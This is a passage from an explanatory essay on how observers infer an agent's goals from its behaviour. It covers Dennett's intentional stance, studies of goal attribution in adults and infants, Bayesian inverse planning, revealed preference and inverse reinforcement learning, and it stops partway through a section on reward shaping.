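# Inferring an Agent's Goals from Its Behaviour, and How the Answer Depends on the Observer

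## What does it mean to say that something has a goal?

People often explain behaviour by citing goals. They say that a colleague left early to catch a train, or that a dog is scratching at the door to get out. A goal, in this sense, is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that an observer cites to explain or predict what a system does. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists study how observers decide what goals a system has, how far its behaviour can settle the question, and whether a goal belongs to the system itself or depends partly on who is describing it.

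A household thermostat is about the simplest case. A thermostat set to 20 degrees can be described as a switch that turns the heating on when the temperature falls to 19 and off when it rises to 21. It can also be described as something that wants the room at 20 degrees and acts whenever it believes the room is too cold or too hot. Both descriptions predict that the heating will turn on and off at the same times.

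The computer scientist John McCarthy took the second description seriously. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he allowed a simple thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He allowed it no belief about whether the heating is on. He granted that nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat, because the mechanism is plain, but he thought it legitimate and modestly useful. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and the same beliefs and goal describe all of them. The description can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house grew too hot, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither belief was to blame, because a controller had "tried" to shut off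 the hot water but couldn't, owing to a stuck valve.

### Three stances

The usual vocabulary for choosing between such descriptions comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three "stances", or strategies for predicting what a thing will do.

An observer taking the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of nature. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The method works for everything in principle, but the calculation is hopeless for anything complicated.

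From the *design stance*, the observer ignores what the thing is made of and assumes that it will work as designed. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction is reliable only while the clock works as designed. To predict what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium, the observer has to go back to physics.

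An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. "Intentional" here is a philosopher's term for states that are about something, as beliefs and desires are, and doesn't mean "deliberate". Dennett's example in 1971 was a chess computer, which was already too complex for its own designers to predict from its program. An opponent does better to work out the best move and expect the computer to make it. The same person can use the intentional stance to play against the computer and the physical stance to repair it.

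An intentional prediction has four steps, as Dennett sets them out:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do what furthers those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Dennett gives rules for deciding which beliefs and desires a system ought to have. His working rule for beliefs is to credit the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A man who was awake and watching while someone loaded a gun knows that it is loaded, and it would take an outlandish story to persuade anyone otherwise. Attributing a false belief also requires an explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. For example, a man may believe something false because he knows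 that Jones told him so and that Jones is generally reliable. For desires, the observer starts with basic ones, such as survival, food and comfort, and adds desires for whatever the system believes is a means to them.

The observer starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and revises this downward when forced to. Dennett observes that when a prediction about a person fails, people first suppose that he hadn't heard or seen something, or that he weighs his goals differently, and only then question his rationality as a whole. So the observer brings the assumption of rationality to the behaviour and can keep it after many failed predictions.

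### Beliefs, desires and actions

Dennett illustrates the method with a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on the left and cheese at the one on the right. The observer credits the mouse with beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are and desires to eat and avoid danger, and so predicts that it will go to the right.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, call beliefs, desires and actions the "intentional triad", and point out that an observer who knows two of them can often predict the third. If the observer knows what the mouse wants and sees it walk left, towards the cat, the observer would naturally conclude that it hasn't noticed the cat. If the mouse has plainly seen both the cat and the cheese and still walks left, its desires must be unusual. Perhaps it has a nest on that side and cares more about the nest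 than about its own safety.

An observer who sees only that a mouse goes right cannot tell what it wants. The mouse may want cheese and believe that there is cheese on the right. It may have no interest in cheese and be getting away from a cat. Or it may detest cheese and wrongly believe that the cheese is on the left. Each of these combinations of desire and belief fully explains the movement, and the list could be extended indefinitely, because almost any desire can be paired with a belief that would make going right sensible.

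Dennett acknowledged that the inference is circular, since an observer has to assume a creature's desires to infer its beliefs from its behaviour, and assume its beliefs to infer its desires. He anchored the inference by looking at what the creature needs to survive and assuming that natural selection had designed it reasonably well. This works for mice because, as Smith and colleagues note, feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are decent guesses at an animal's motives in most situations, so an observer can hold the desires fixed and infer the beliefs. They think language models are harder because the observer is often unsure of both their beliefs and their desires.

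Even in favourable cases the answer is imprecise. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who arrives at the office and says he has left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes he left it on the bed, in a coat pocket, or just somewhere in the bedroom.

All of these inferences also assume that the mouse does what it thinks will get it what it wants. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), accepts this rule as true by definition, and therefore finds it of little help by itself. The rule determines how an animal's beliefs and desires must fit together, but not what they are. An animal may also reason badly, or panic and run the wrong way, so it helps to have separate names for what an agent wants and for how it gets from wanting to acting.

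### Policy, reward function and planner

The mouse is on a board of nine squares and can see all of them. It moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and the game ends when it reaches the cheese or the cat.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | cat | | cheese |
| **Centre** | | | |
| **Bottom** | | mouse | |

A *policy* is the complete rule that determines what a system does in each situation. One policy for this board is to go right in the left and middle columns and up in the right-hand column. This takes the mouse from its starting square right, up, and up again to the cheese, although cheese is not part of the rule. The rule also covers squares that the mouse may never visit. A policy can give probabilities instead of definite moves, such as going up half the time and right half the time from the centre square.

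A *reward function*, or utility function, expresses a goal as numbers that measure how good each state, action or outcome is for the agent. If reaching the cheese is worth 10, reaching the cat is worth −10, and each move subtracts 1, then the three-move walk to the cheese totals 10 − 3 = 7. A five-move detour to the cheese totals 5, and the three-move walk to the cat totals −13.

A *planner* is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including the agent's biases and mistakes. If the planner compares all routes, picks the one with the highest total reward and goes right whenever there is a tie, it produces exactly the policy above. With the same reward function, a planner that looks only one move ahead produces quite different behaviour. From the starting square, every available move gives a reward of −1 and none reaches the cheese, so the mouse wanders at random until it happens to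 be next to the cheese, and then steps onto it.

These terms roughly match the triad. The reward function represents the desires, and the policy is what the agent would do in every situation. The planner includes both beliefs and reasoning, so a mouse that mistakes the cat for cheese has an ordinary reward function and a faulty planner. Describing the thermostat as a switch states its policy, while saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees states something like a reward function and assumes a competent planner. An observer sees only behaviour, which is at best the whole policy and usually just part of it.

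### Whether, which and how strongly

When people talk about goals, they ordinarily don't separate three questions: whether a system has goals at all, which goals it has, and how strongly it pursues them.

A system doesn't have goals just because someone can describe it as having them. Dennett's example is the lectern in a lecture hall. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew it wouldn't move, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

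Bennett thinks that attributing a goal requires more than predictive success. He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A single stimulus and response explain everything it does, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. Another animal might get food in many different ways, prompted by many different sights and smells. These episodes may have nothing in common except that food was available and the animal did something likely to get it. Bennett thinks an observer is entitled to mention the goal here because it groups together events that a chemical account would leave unconnected. He doubts that a thermostat meets this standard. McCarthy would count it as a minimal case, and in his *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) he compares calling a thermostat intentional to including 1 or 2 in the number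 system.

An experimenter can also test for a goal by making the outcome more or less attractive. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), describes one such test, from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson counts the pressing as a habit rather than goal-directed.

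Even if a system passes such tests, we still don't know which goal it has. The policy "right, then up" equally suits a mouse that wants cheese and one that likes the top right-hand corner because it is warm. Moving the cheese would show which goal the mouse has. Similarly, the thermostat's clicks alone don't show whether it "wants" exactly 20 degrees or anything between 19 and 21. They don't even show that its goal concerns heat. Dennett points out that an engineer could connect the same control mechanism to other inputs and outputs to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

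It is also a mistake to infer a system's goal from the benefit it gets. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, which one can check with artificial lamps, while its function is to maintain their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks the biological benefit is more likely something such as avoiding predators, but he accepts that goal and function can differ. Some things, such as a stag's antlers, can have a function but not a goal.

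"How strongly" has at least two meanings. It may mean how much the goal matters relative to other things. If cheese is worth 10 and a move costs 1, the mouse gains by walking up to nine squares for it. If cheese is worth only 2, a mouse that can stay put at no cost won't walk three squares. "How strongly" may also mean how firmly the goal organises the behaviour. Okasha reports two marks of this from the philosopher Ernest Nagel: *plasticity*, reaching the same end by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistence*, compensating for disturbances so as to keep to the end. The term *goal-directedness* is best kept for how well pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour, which several researchers have tried to measure.

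Knowing how strongly something tends toward an outcome doesn't settle whether that outcome is its goal. Nagel needed a further condition to exclude a marble that rolls down the side of a bowl and comes to rest at the bottom. People often take up a goal and drop it within the hour, as Okasha remarks, but nobody concludes that they never had it.

### What "observer-relative" means

If someone takes a stone home from a beach and uses it to hold down letters, it becomes a paperweight, though its mass and chemical composition stay the same. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle uses the stone and the paperweight to distinguish *intrinsic* facts from *observer-relative* ones. The object's being a stone is intrinsic because it would be a stone even if nobody had ever existed. Its being a paperweight is observer-relative because that depends on people using or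 regarding it as one. More broadly, a description is observer-relative if it is true of a thing only in relation to an observer's purposes, knowledge or way of describing it.

Observer-relative facts needn't be matters of opinion. Anyone who walks into the room can find out that the stone is a paperweight, and a visitor who denies it is wrong. Searle contrasts this with "the moon is beautiful tonight", which is both observer-relative and a matter of taste. The owner's attitude is not itself observer-relative, because it is an intrinsic fact about the owner that they treat the stone as a paperweight.

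Searle extends the idea to biology, where it is more contentious. On his view, it is an intrinsic fact that the heart pumps blood, but calling this its *function* adds a judgement that survival is worth having. If people thought that glorifying God by making thumping noises mattered most, the heart's function would be to thump, and a louder heart would be better. He doesn't treat a person's beliefs and desires this way, since he counts mental states as intrinsic.

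Philosophers disagree about whether having a goal is more like the stone's having a mass or its being a paperweight. A householder might say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, while an engineer says that it wants nothing. They can't both be right if having a goal is like having a mass, but perhaps they can if it is like being a paperweight, provided that each description serves its user's purpose.

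## How do people infer goals from what they see?

People can choose whether to say that a thermostat wants the room warm, but with many other things they seem to see a goal before considering whether the thing could have one. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, first with adults watching moving shapes and later with infants. Mathematical models can now predict which goal people will name, at least in simple settings.

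### Moving shapes

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, used cardboard cut-outs to make a stop-motion film of about two and a half minutes. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The triangles collide repeatedly while the disc goes into the rectangle. The large triangle follows it in, and the disc gets out. Finally, the disc and the small triangle leave the screen together, and the large triangle breaks the rectangle's walls.

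They showed the film twice to each of three groups of women undergraduates. They asked the 34 women in the first group only to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, though she called the triangle "he" by the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living beings, nearly always people (two women saw birds), and 19 of them told a connected story.

Heider and Simmel told the 36 participants in the second group to treat the shapes as people, so it is unremarkable that they all did. But the instruction doesn't explain how closely they agreed on the details. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house to hide or protect itself. They agreed less about why the triangles fought. Half thought two men were fighting over a woman, about 30% blamed the large triangle's character,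 and one saw an angry mother whose children had come home late.

No answer was correct, because the cardboard shapes had no motives. Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the movement produced the answers. They suggest that the small triangle and the disc seem to be allies because they often move together and leave together. The large triangle seems to win the fight because it hits more often and drives the other triangle back. When they showed the film backwards to a third group, of 44, all but two women still saw human actions, but the stories varied much more. In one story, the large triangle is a prisoner and the disc has come to kill him.

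### Infants, obstacles and reaching hands

Adults may have learned to read shapes this way from the many stories they have seen. Infants have had less opportunity to learn it, but they can't say what they see, so experimenters measure how long they look. The experimenters repeat a scene until the infant loses interest, then change it in one of two ways. Infants usually look longer at the change that surprises them more.

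Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed infants an animation in which a small circle approaches a large one, jumps over a rectangle between them, and makes contact. The rectangle was then removed, and some infants saw the small circle make the same jump while others saw it go straight across. An infant who had noticed only the movement should have looked longer at the straight path, which was newer to them. The infants looked longer at the jump, as we would expect if they thought the small circle was trying to reach the large one and would take the shortest way.

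To check whether infants just like looking at jumps, the experimenters showed other infants the same jump with the rectangle standing behind the small circle, where it was never in the way. These infants didn't look longer at the old jump in the test. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports that nine-month-olds respond to the obstacle as 12-month-olds do.

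*The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) describes an experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward (1998). Infants of six and nine months watched a human hand repeatedly reach for and grasp one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys behind a screen, and the hand reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. Both age groups looked longer when the hand took the other toy, even though it followed the familiar path. They showed no such preference when a rod or a mechanical claw did the reaching.

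*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo and colleagues, 2023) found that infants can infer the goal of a reach before they can reach for things themselves. First-hand experience therefore can't be necessary, contrary to Woodward's view that infants gradually learn which actions have goals by performing those actions.

Csibra has a different worry about the reaching experiment. Infants might associate the hand with a particular toy without thinking that the hand moved *in order to* get it. A later experiment by Woodward and Jessica Sommerville comes closer to testing this. A hand touched one of two transparent boxes, opened it and took out the toy inside. The experimenters then swapped the toys, and 12-month-olds looked longer if the hand touched the same box as before, which now held the other toy. In a second version, the toys lay in front of the boxes, so opening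 a box was pointless, and infants formed no particular expectation about which box the hand would touch.

*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) explains such results with a "principle of rational action", under which a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the best available way to reach that goal in the circumstances. An observer who knows two of the three elements (the action, the goal and the physical constraints) can infer the third, as with the intentional triad. In the jumping experiment, infants knew the goal and the constraints and predicted the action.

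Infants can also infer a goal that they never see achieved. Csibra describes an animation in which a large ball follows a small one, which slips through a narrow gap between two barriers. The large ball goes round the barriers and continues in the same direction, but it never catches the small ball on screen. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. In another test the small ball stopped, and the infants looked longer if the large ball went past it. Infants can even infer a constraint they can't see. Wagner reports in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events* that when part of the scene is hidden and something jumps for no visible reason, infants infer that the hidden part contains a barrier.

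None of this shows that infants think about beliefs or desires. Csibra and Gergely compare two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only an outcome, whereas "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a mental state. They argue that infants begin with the first kind of explanation and later extend it into the second. This is a weaker claim than the 1995 paper's title suggests. Premack and Premack thought the paper's data were interesting but didn't support its interpretation.

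### Cues to a goal

Biro and colleagues separate cues about what a thing *is* from cues about what it is *doing*. Eyes, a face or hands suggest a human being. An object that starts to move by itself, or abruptly changes direction, suggests an agent of some kind. Three features of the behaviour itself suggest a goal:

- It shows what Nagel called plasticity and psychologists call *equifinality*, reaching the same end by different routes.
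- It adjusts when the circumstances change, as the small circle does when it stops jumping once the obstacle has gone.
- It takes an efficient route to the end, given what is in the way.

Psychologists disagree about whether infants must recognise a thing as human, or as an agent, before they attribute a goal to it. The experiments that Biro and colleagues review suggest that it doesn't have to look human, because infants of five and a half months attribute a goal to a box that moves by itself. Seeing a human hand isn't always enough. Infants of six and nine months saw no goal when the back of a hand dropped onto a toy, but six-month-olds did see one if the hand then carried the toy somewhere else. Older infants attributed a goal to a wooden rod if they saw only that it moved by itself and had an obvious effect, while the youngest, at six months, also had to see it reach the toy in varied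 ways.

Efficiency is a useful cue, but it can mislead. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill gives three reasons in *Mindreading & Joint Action*. First, actions have side effects. In *Interacting mindreaders* (2012), he imagines that Hannah kicks a ball, which stops her sisters from scoring and breaks a window. The kick may be an excellent way to break a window, but that wasn't her goal. Second, agents trade effort against reliability, so a person may sensibly take a longer route that is more certain to work. Third, the observer has to judge efficiency roughly as well as the agent does, since a detour looks pointless to someone who doesn't know the bridge is closed.

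### Inverse planning

An action may fit several goals to different degrees, and the principle of rational action doesn't say how to compare them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the comparison into a calculation. Planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. They propose that observers carry in their heads a model of how agents plan, and run it backwards from the actions to the goal. (Computer scientists use the same inversion to compute reward functions from behaviour, and call it inverse reinforcement learning.)

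The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left-hand side is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions. The first term on the right, the *likelihood*, is how probable those actions would be if the agent had that goal. The second, the *prior*, is how probable the goal was beforehand. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for each possible goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

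Suppose someone could be walking to A or to B, and the observer thinks both equally likely. The walker takes a path that someone going to B would take with probability 0.8 and someone going to A would take with probability 0.1. Multiplying each by the prior probability of 0.5 gives 0.40 for B and 0.05 for A. The probability that the walker is going to B is therefore 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89.

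The likelihoods come from the planner. In the model that Baker and colleagues use, every move carries a penalty until the agent reaches the goal, so a perfectly rational agent takes the shortest path. Real agents sometimes don't, so the model makes the probability of each move proportional to exp(β × value). A move has a higher value if it leads to the goal with a smaller total penalty. The parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the best move. If one of two moves has a value one unit higher, an agent with β = 2 chooses it 88% of the time, and an agent with β = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. With β = 0, the agent chooses at random.

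The observer's estimate of β affects the answer. Suppose a walker has two possible moves and takes the one that is better by one unit if the goal is B, but worse by one unit if the goal is A. Starting from equal priors, an observer who assumes β = 2 gives B a probability of 88%, while one who assumes β = 0.5 gives it 62%. The second observer thinks the walker is more erratic and so learns less from the same step.

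To find out whether people's judgements follow this pattern, Baker and colleagues ran three experiments with 55 participants from MIT's subject pool. They told participants that the dots moving around a grid were intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, the grid had three marked goals and a wall, sometimes with a gap. Sixteen people watched 99 animations, each paused partway, and rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four journeys by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place.

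The researchers compared a simple rule of thumb and three versions of inverse planning that differ in the goals they allow. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Model | What it assumes about the goal | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
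| M2 | The goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3 | A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H | Whatever the agent last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb, H, uses only the last move, yet it does almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because the last move and the whole path usually point to the same goal. The trials where they don't are more informative. In some of these, the alien walked round the wall although it could have gone through the gap, and its most recent steps suited A and B equally. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The inverse planning models also rate A higher, whereas H rates the two nearly equally.

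The third experiment deals with the more general problem that infinitely many goals fit any path. A commuter who strays from the direct route home may be wandering, or may want to stop at the market. An observer could explain every wobble by adding another stop. Bayes' rule limits this, because a goal with extra stops fits the path better but has a lower prior probability. The extra stop becomes the better explanation if the detour is large, or if the commuter passes through the same place from several different starting points. People's predictions followed both patterns, and M3 reproduced them closely.

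The results are good evidence that people consider the routes an agent could have taken but didn't. They are weaker evidence for any one model of what people think goals are like, since M2 did best in two experiments and M3 in one. The researchers also fitted β separately for each experiment, and the best values for the top models were 2, 0.5 and 5. They suggest that the low value in the second experiment may be partly due to the instructions, which said that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. Participants may have taken this as a hint that the aliens were erratic. Because the instructions described the aliens as intelligent, the experiments tested how people choose between goals and don't show how people decide that something has goals at all.

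Later versions of the model cover more everyday situations. Liu (2021) describes observers who treat the effort of an action and the reward of its outcome as separate causes of behaviour. These observers would infer that someone who climbs a high wall to get a toy probably values it more than someone who would only step over a low one. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extends inverse planning to agents whose goal is to help or hinder another agent.

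### What the observer brings

Two observers can agree about β and still disagree about the goal if they start with different priors. If the observer in the earlier example knows that the walker goes to A nine times out of ten, the products become 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for B and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for A. The probability of B falls from 0.89 to 0.47, although the path is the same. Valérian Chambon and colleagues (2011) found that people's judgments also shift with their expectations. They varied how much of an action participants could see and which intentions they had come to expect, and participants relied more on their expectations when they saw less.

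Moral judgement also affects whether people call an outcome intentional, which is harder to justify as good inference. Joshua Knobe (2003) told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme to make money. The chairman knows that it will also harm the environment and says he doesn't care. When asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, 82% said yes. Other people heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said that he helped the environment intentionally. In both stories his goal is profit and he is indifferent to the side effect. People may use "intentionally" partly to assign blame, in which case the two groups may agree about his goal and differ only in how they describe what he did.

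People also seem to lean towards seeing actions as intentional. Evelyn Rosset (2008) gave adults short descriptions of actions that someone might do either on purpose or by accident. Those who had to answer quickly chose "on purpose" more often than those who had time to think. She concluded that people assume intention by default and need some effort to reject it.

Culture influences how people explain behaviour. Joan Miller (1984) asked Americans and Hindu Indians to explain things that people they knew had done. American adults referred more to the person's character, and Indian adults more to the social situation. Young children in the two countries differed much less, which suggests that people acquire these habits as they grow up.

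An observer's motives also matter, particularly when the agent isn't human. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo (2007) proposed that people attribute human qualities to animals and gadgets mainly because knowledge about humans comes to mind easily, because they want to understand and control what is around them, and because they want company. If they are right, a lonely person should be more likely to think that a pet or a machine has feelings, and someone whose computer keeps crashing should be more likely to think it has a will of its own. These predictions are about the observer, and would hold even if the pet and the computer behaved identically for everyone.

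Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, think observers can't avoid making such assumptions. They discuss a standard test for children, in which Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to the green one. Most people over the age of four or five say that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard. But he might know that his mother prefers to keep food in the green one, or even believe that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard every day except Thursdays. Ruling out all such possibilities would take infinitely many observations, so people rely on background assumptions, and they agree about Maxi because they make the same ones.

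Apperly and colleagues add that the best assumptions depend on the observer's purpose, since those that work well for predicting someone may work less well for blaming them. They conclude that reading minds well partly means making attributions that other people, including the target, would find plausible, and they compare it with choosing a suitable present. This view helps explain why some adults are better at it than others even though nearly all understand what beliefs and desires are. It also means that success depends partly on agreement, so a group that shares a mistaken assumption could count as reading minds well.

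### Observers who can take part

The observers in these experiments could not join in. In *Interacting mindreaders*, Butterfill argues that this deprives them of a kind of evidence. He starts with a problem he calls *opaque means*. Someone who has never seen a baker's lame, a blade for scoring dough, may watch a baker use one and have no idea what it is for. Scoring the dough is an efficient way to stop the loaf from cracking, but the observer doesn't know that and so can't use efficiency to infer the goal.

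Now suppose that a parent is struggling to get a twin pram onto a bus. A stranger takes hold of the front wheels, makes eye contact and smiles. The parent can reason as follows:

1. You are about to try to do something jointly with me.
2. I am not going to change my goal.
3. So your goal will be my goal, which is to get the pram onto the bus.

The parent doesn't have to understand what the stranger does next. If the stranger tips the pram in a way that looks like taking it off the bus, the parent still has reason to think she is helping. Inferring that she is helping can narrow the possible interpretations of her movements, even when the movements alone would suggest the wrong one.

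Butterfill uses this to reinterpret an experiment by Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello, in which chimpanzees had to find food in one of two containers. They succeeded when they saw another chimpanzee try and fail to reach the right container, but not reliably when a human pointed at it. The usual explanation is that chimpanzees don't understand communication. Butterfill suggests that they also failed to treat the human as a partner. A chimpanzee that treated the human as a partner could take the pointing for a kind of failed reach, and would find the food without understanding pointing.

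The inference can be wrong, because the stranger may have misunderstood what the parent is doing, or may be offering to help in order to steer the parent towards something else. A bystander who knows what the parent wants can also infer that the stranger wants the same, but the bystander has to find out the parent's goal first, while the parent normally knows it already. Butterfill's claim is about what evidence is available in principle, and he leaves open whether people or animals reason in this way.

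Taking part can also help when beliefs differ. Suppose there is a cat in one box and an owl in another, and Ayesha wrongly assumes that you know which is which. If you reach for the owl's box thinking that the cat is inside, she will conclude that you want the owl. But if she wants the cat and you have already signalled that you are helping her, she can infer that you are after the cat without knowing where you think it is. This depends on your having understood what she wants. If you thought she wanted the owl, she will be wrong about your goal.

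## What can be recovered if the agent is assumed to be rational?

In the experiments on inverse planning, observers chose among two or three goals that the experimenters had marked on a grid. Observers usually have no such list, and an agent might want anything. To see how far behaviour can narrow the possibilities, it helps to start with a favourable case, in which the agent is rational and the observer can watch it for as long as they like. Economists were among the first to study this case.

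### Revealed preference

In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed that economists start from what consumers buy instead of speculating about what goes on in their minds. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has *revealed* that she prefers the first. Samuelson required only that she never also reveal the opposite preference, a condition economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference.

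Suppose one basket holds four apples and one loaf, and another holds one apple and two loaves. Apples cost £1 and loaves £2, so the baskets cost £6 and £5. The shopper buys the first, which reveals that she prefers it. Later the price of a loaf rises to £3, and both baskets cost £7. If she now buys the second, she violates the axiom. Assuming that she always likes having more, no fixed ranking of baskets explains both purchases. But if she buys the second basket on a day when she can't afford the first, she reveals nothing about which she prefers.

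Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that if a finite record of purchases contains no contradictions of this kind, including indirect ones that run through several baskets, then some utility function fits the whole record. Many others fit it too, including every function that ranks the baskets in the same order, so purchases can reveal a ranking but not how much more the shopper likes one basket than another.

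Amartya Sen criticised the approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). Choices reveal preferences only if people choose what they prefer, which is an assumption about their minds that the theory was supposed to do without. He used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Suppose both stay silent because they think it wrong to let the other down. An observer who went by their choices would conclude that each prefers the longer sentence, though they may prefer the shorter one and be following a moral code.

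If economists count the code as part of people's preferences, then "preference" means whatever lies behind a choice, and we can no longer assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer.

### The inverse problem

Shoppers choose among baskets once and go home. A mouse crossing a board makes a series of choices, each of which affects the ones it can make later. The standard model of such a series is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 when it comes one step later and 0.81 when it comes two steps later. A rational agent maximises the expected value of

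r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on.

Normally one knows the rewards and works out the best policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, turned this around. Their observer knows the environment and the agent's optimal policy, and has to find the reward function. They worked out exactly which reward functions fit. When rewards depend only on the state, a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

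(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows its policy and when it takes action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. So the inequality means that the agent never gains by taking a different action for one step and then returning to its policy.

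If every reward is zero, both sides of that comparison are zero and the inequality holds for any policy. An agent that wants nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it might behave exactly like an agent that wants cheese. The same is true if every state has the same reward. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a method guaranteed to recognise the agent that wants nothing would misjudge some agents that want something. They therefore require a method to succeed only when the true rewards aren't all equal.

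Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick, from all the rewards that fit, those that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Their method can also include a penalty that keeps most of the rewards at zero. In their survey of work in economics and machine learning, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) report a later finding that the method with this penalty amounts to Bayesian inference with a prior that favours zero rewards. The preference for simple goals therefore comes from the observer, not from evidence in the agent's behaviour.

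Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep the whole set of rewards that fit rather than picking one. They allow for demonstrators who fall short of the best policy by up to a stated amount. Each new demonstrator can only remove rewards from the set, and the constant reward always remains.

### Rescaling and shaping

Even if we set aside constant rewards, some changes to a reward function have no effect on a rational agent's behaviour. The simplest is a change of units. Amin and Singh give the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the agent behaves as before. They consider this no more important than whether we count money in dollars or cents. That seems right for a single agent, but not knowing the units limits comparisons between agents.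 If one mouse will walk twice as far as another for cheese, it could like cheese more or mind walking less.

A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ for each state, called its potential, and replace each reward r with

r' = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Suppose a corridor has three places in a row, A, B and C. The agent can step left, step right or stay put, and its walk ends when it enters C. Entering C gives a reward of 1, every other action gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Φ is 0.5 at B and 0 at A and C.

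| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.45 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.05 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent at A that walks straight to C gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original rewards and 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 under the shaped rewards. It also gains nothing by going back and forth, because the 0.5 it loses on leaving B, discounted to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, cancels the 0.45 it got for entering.

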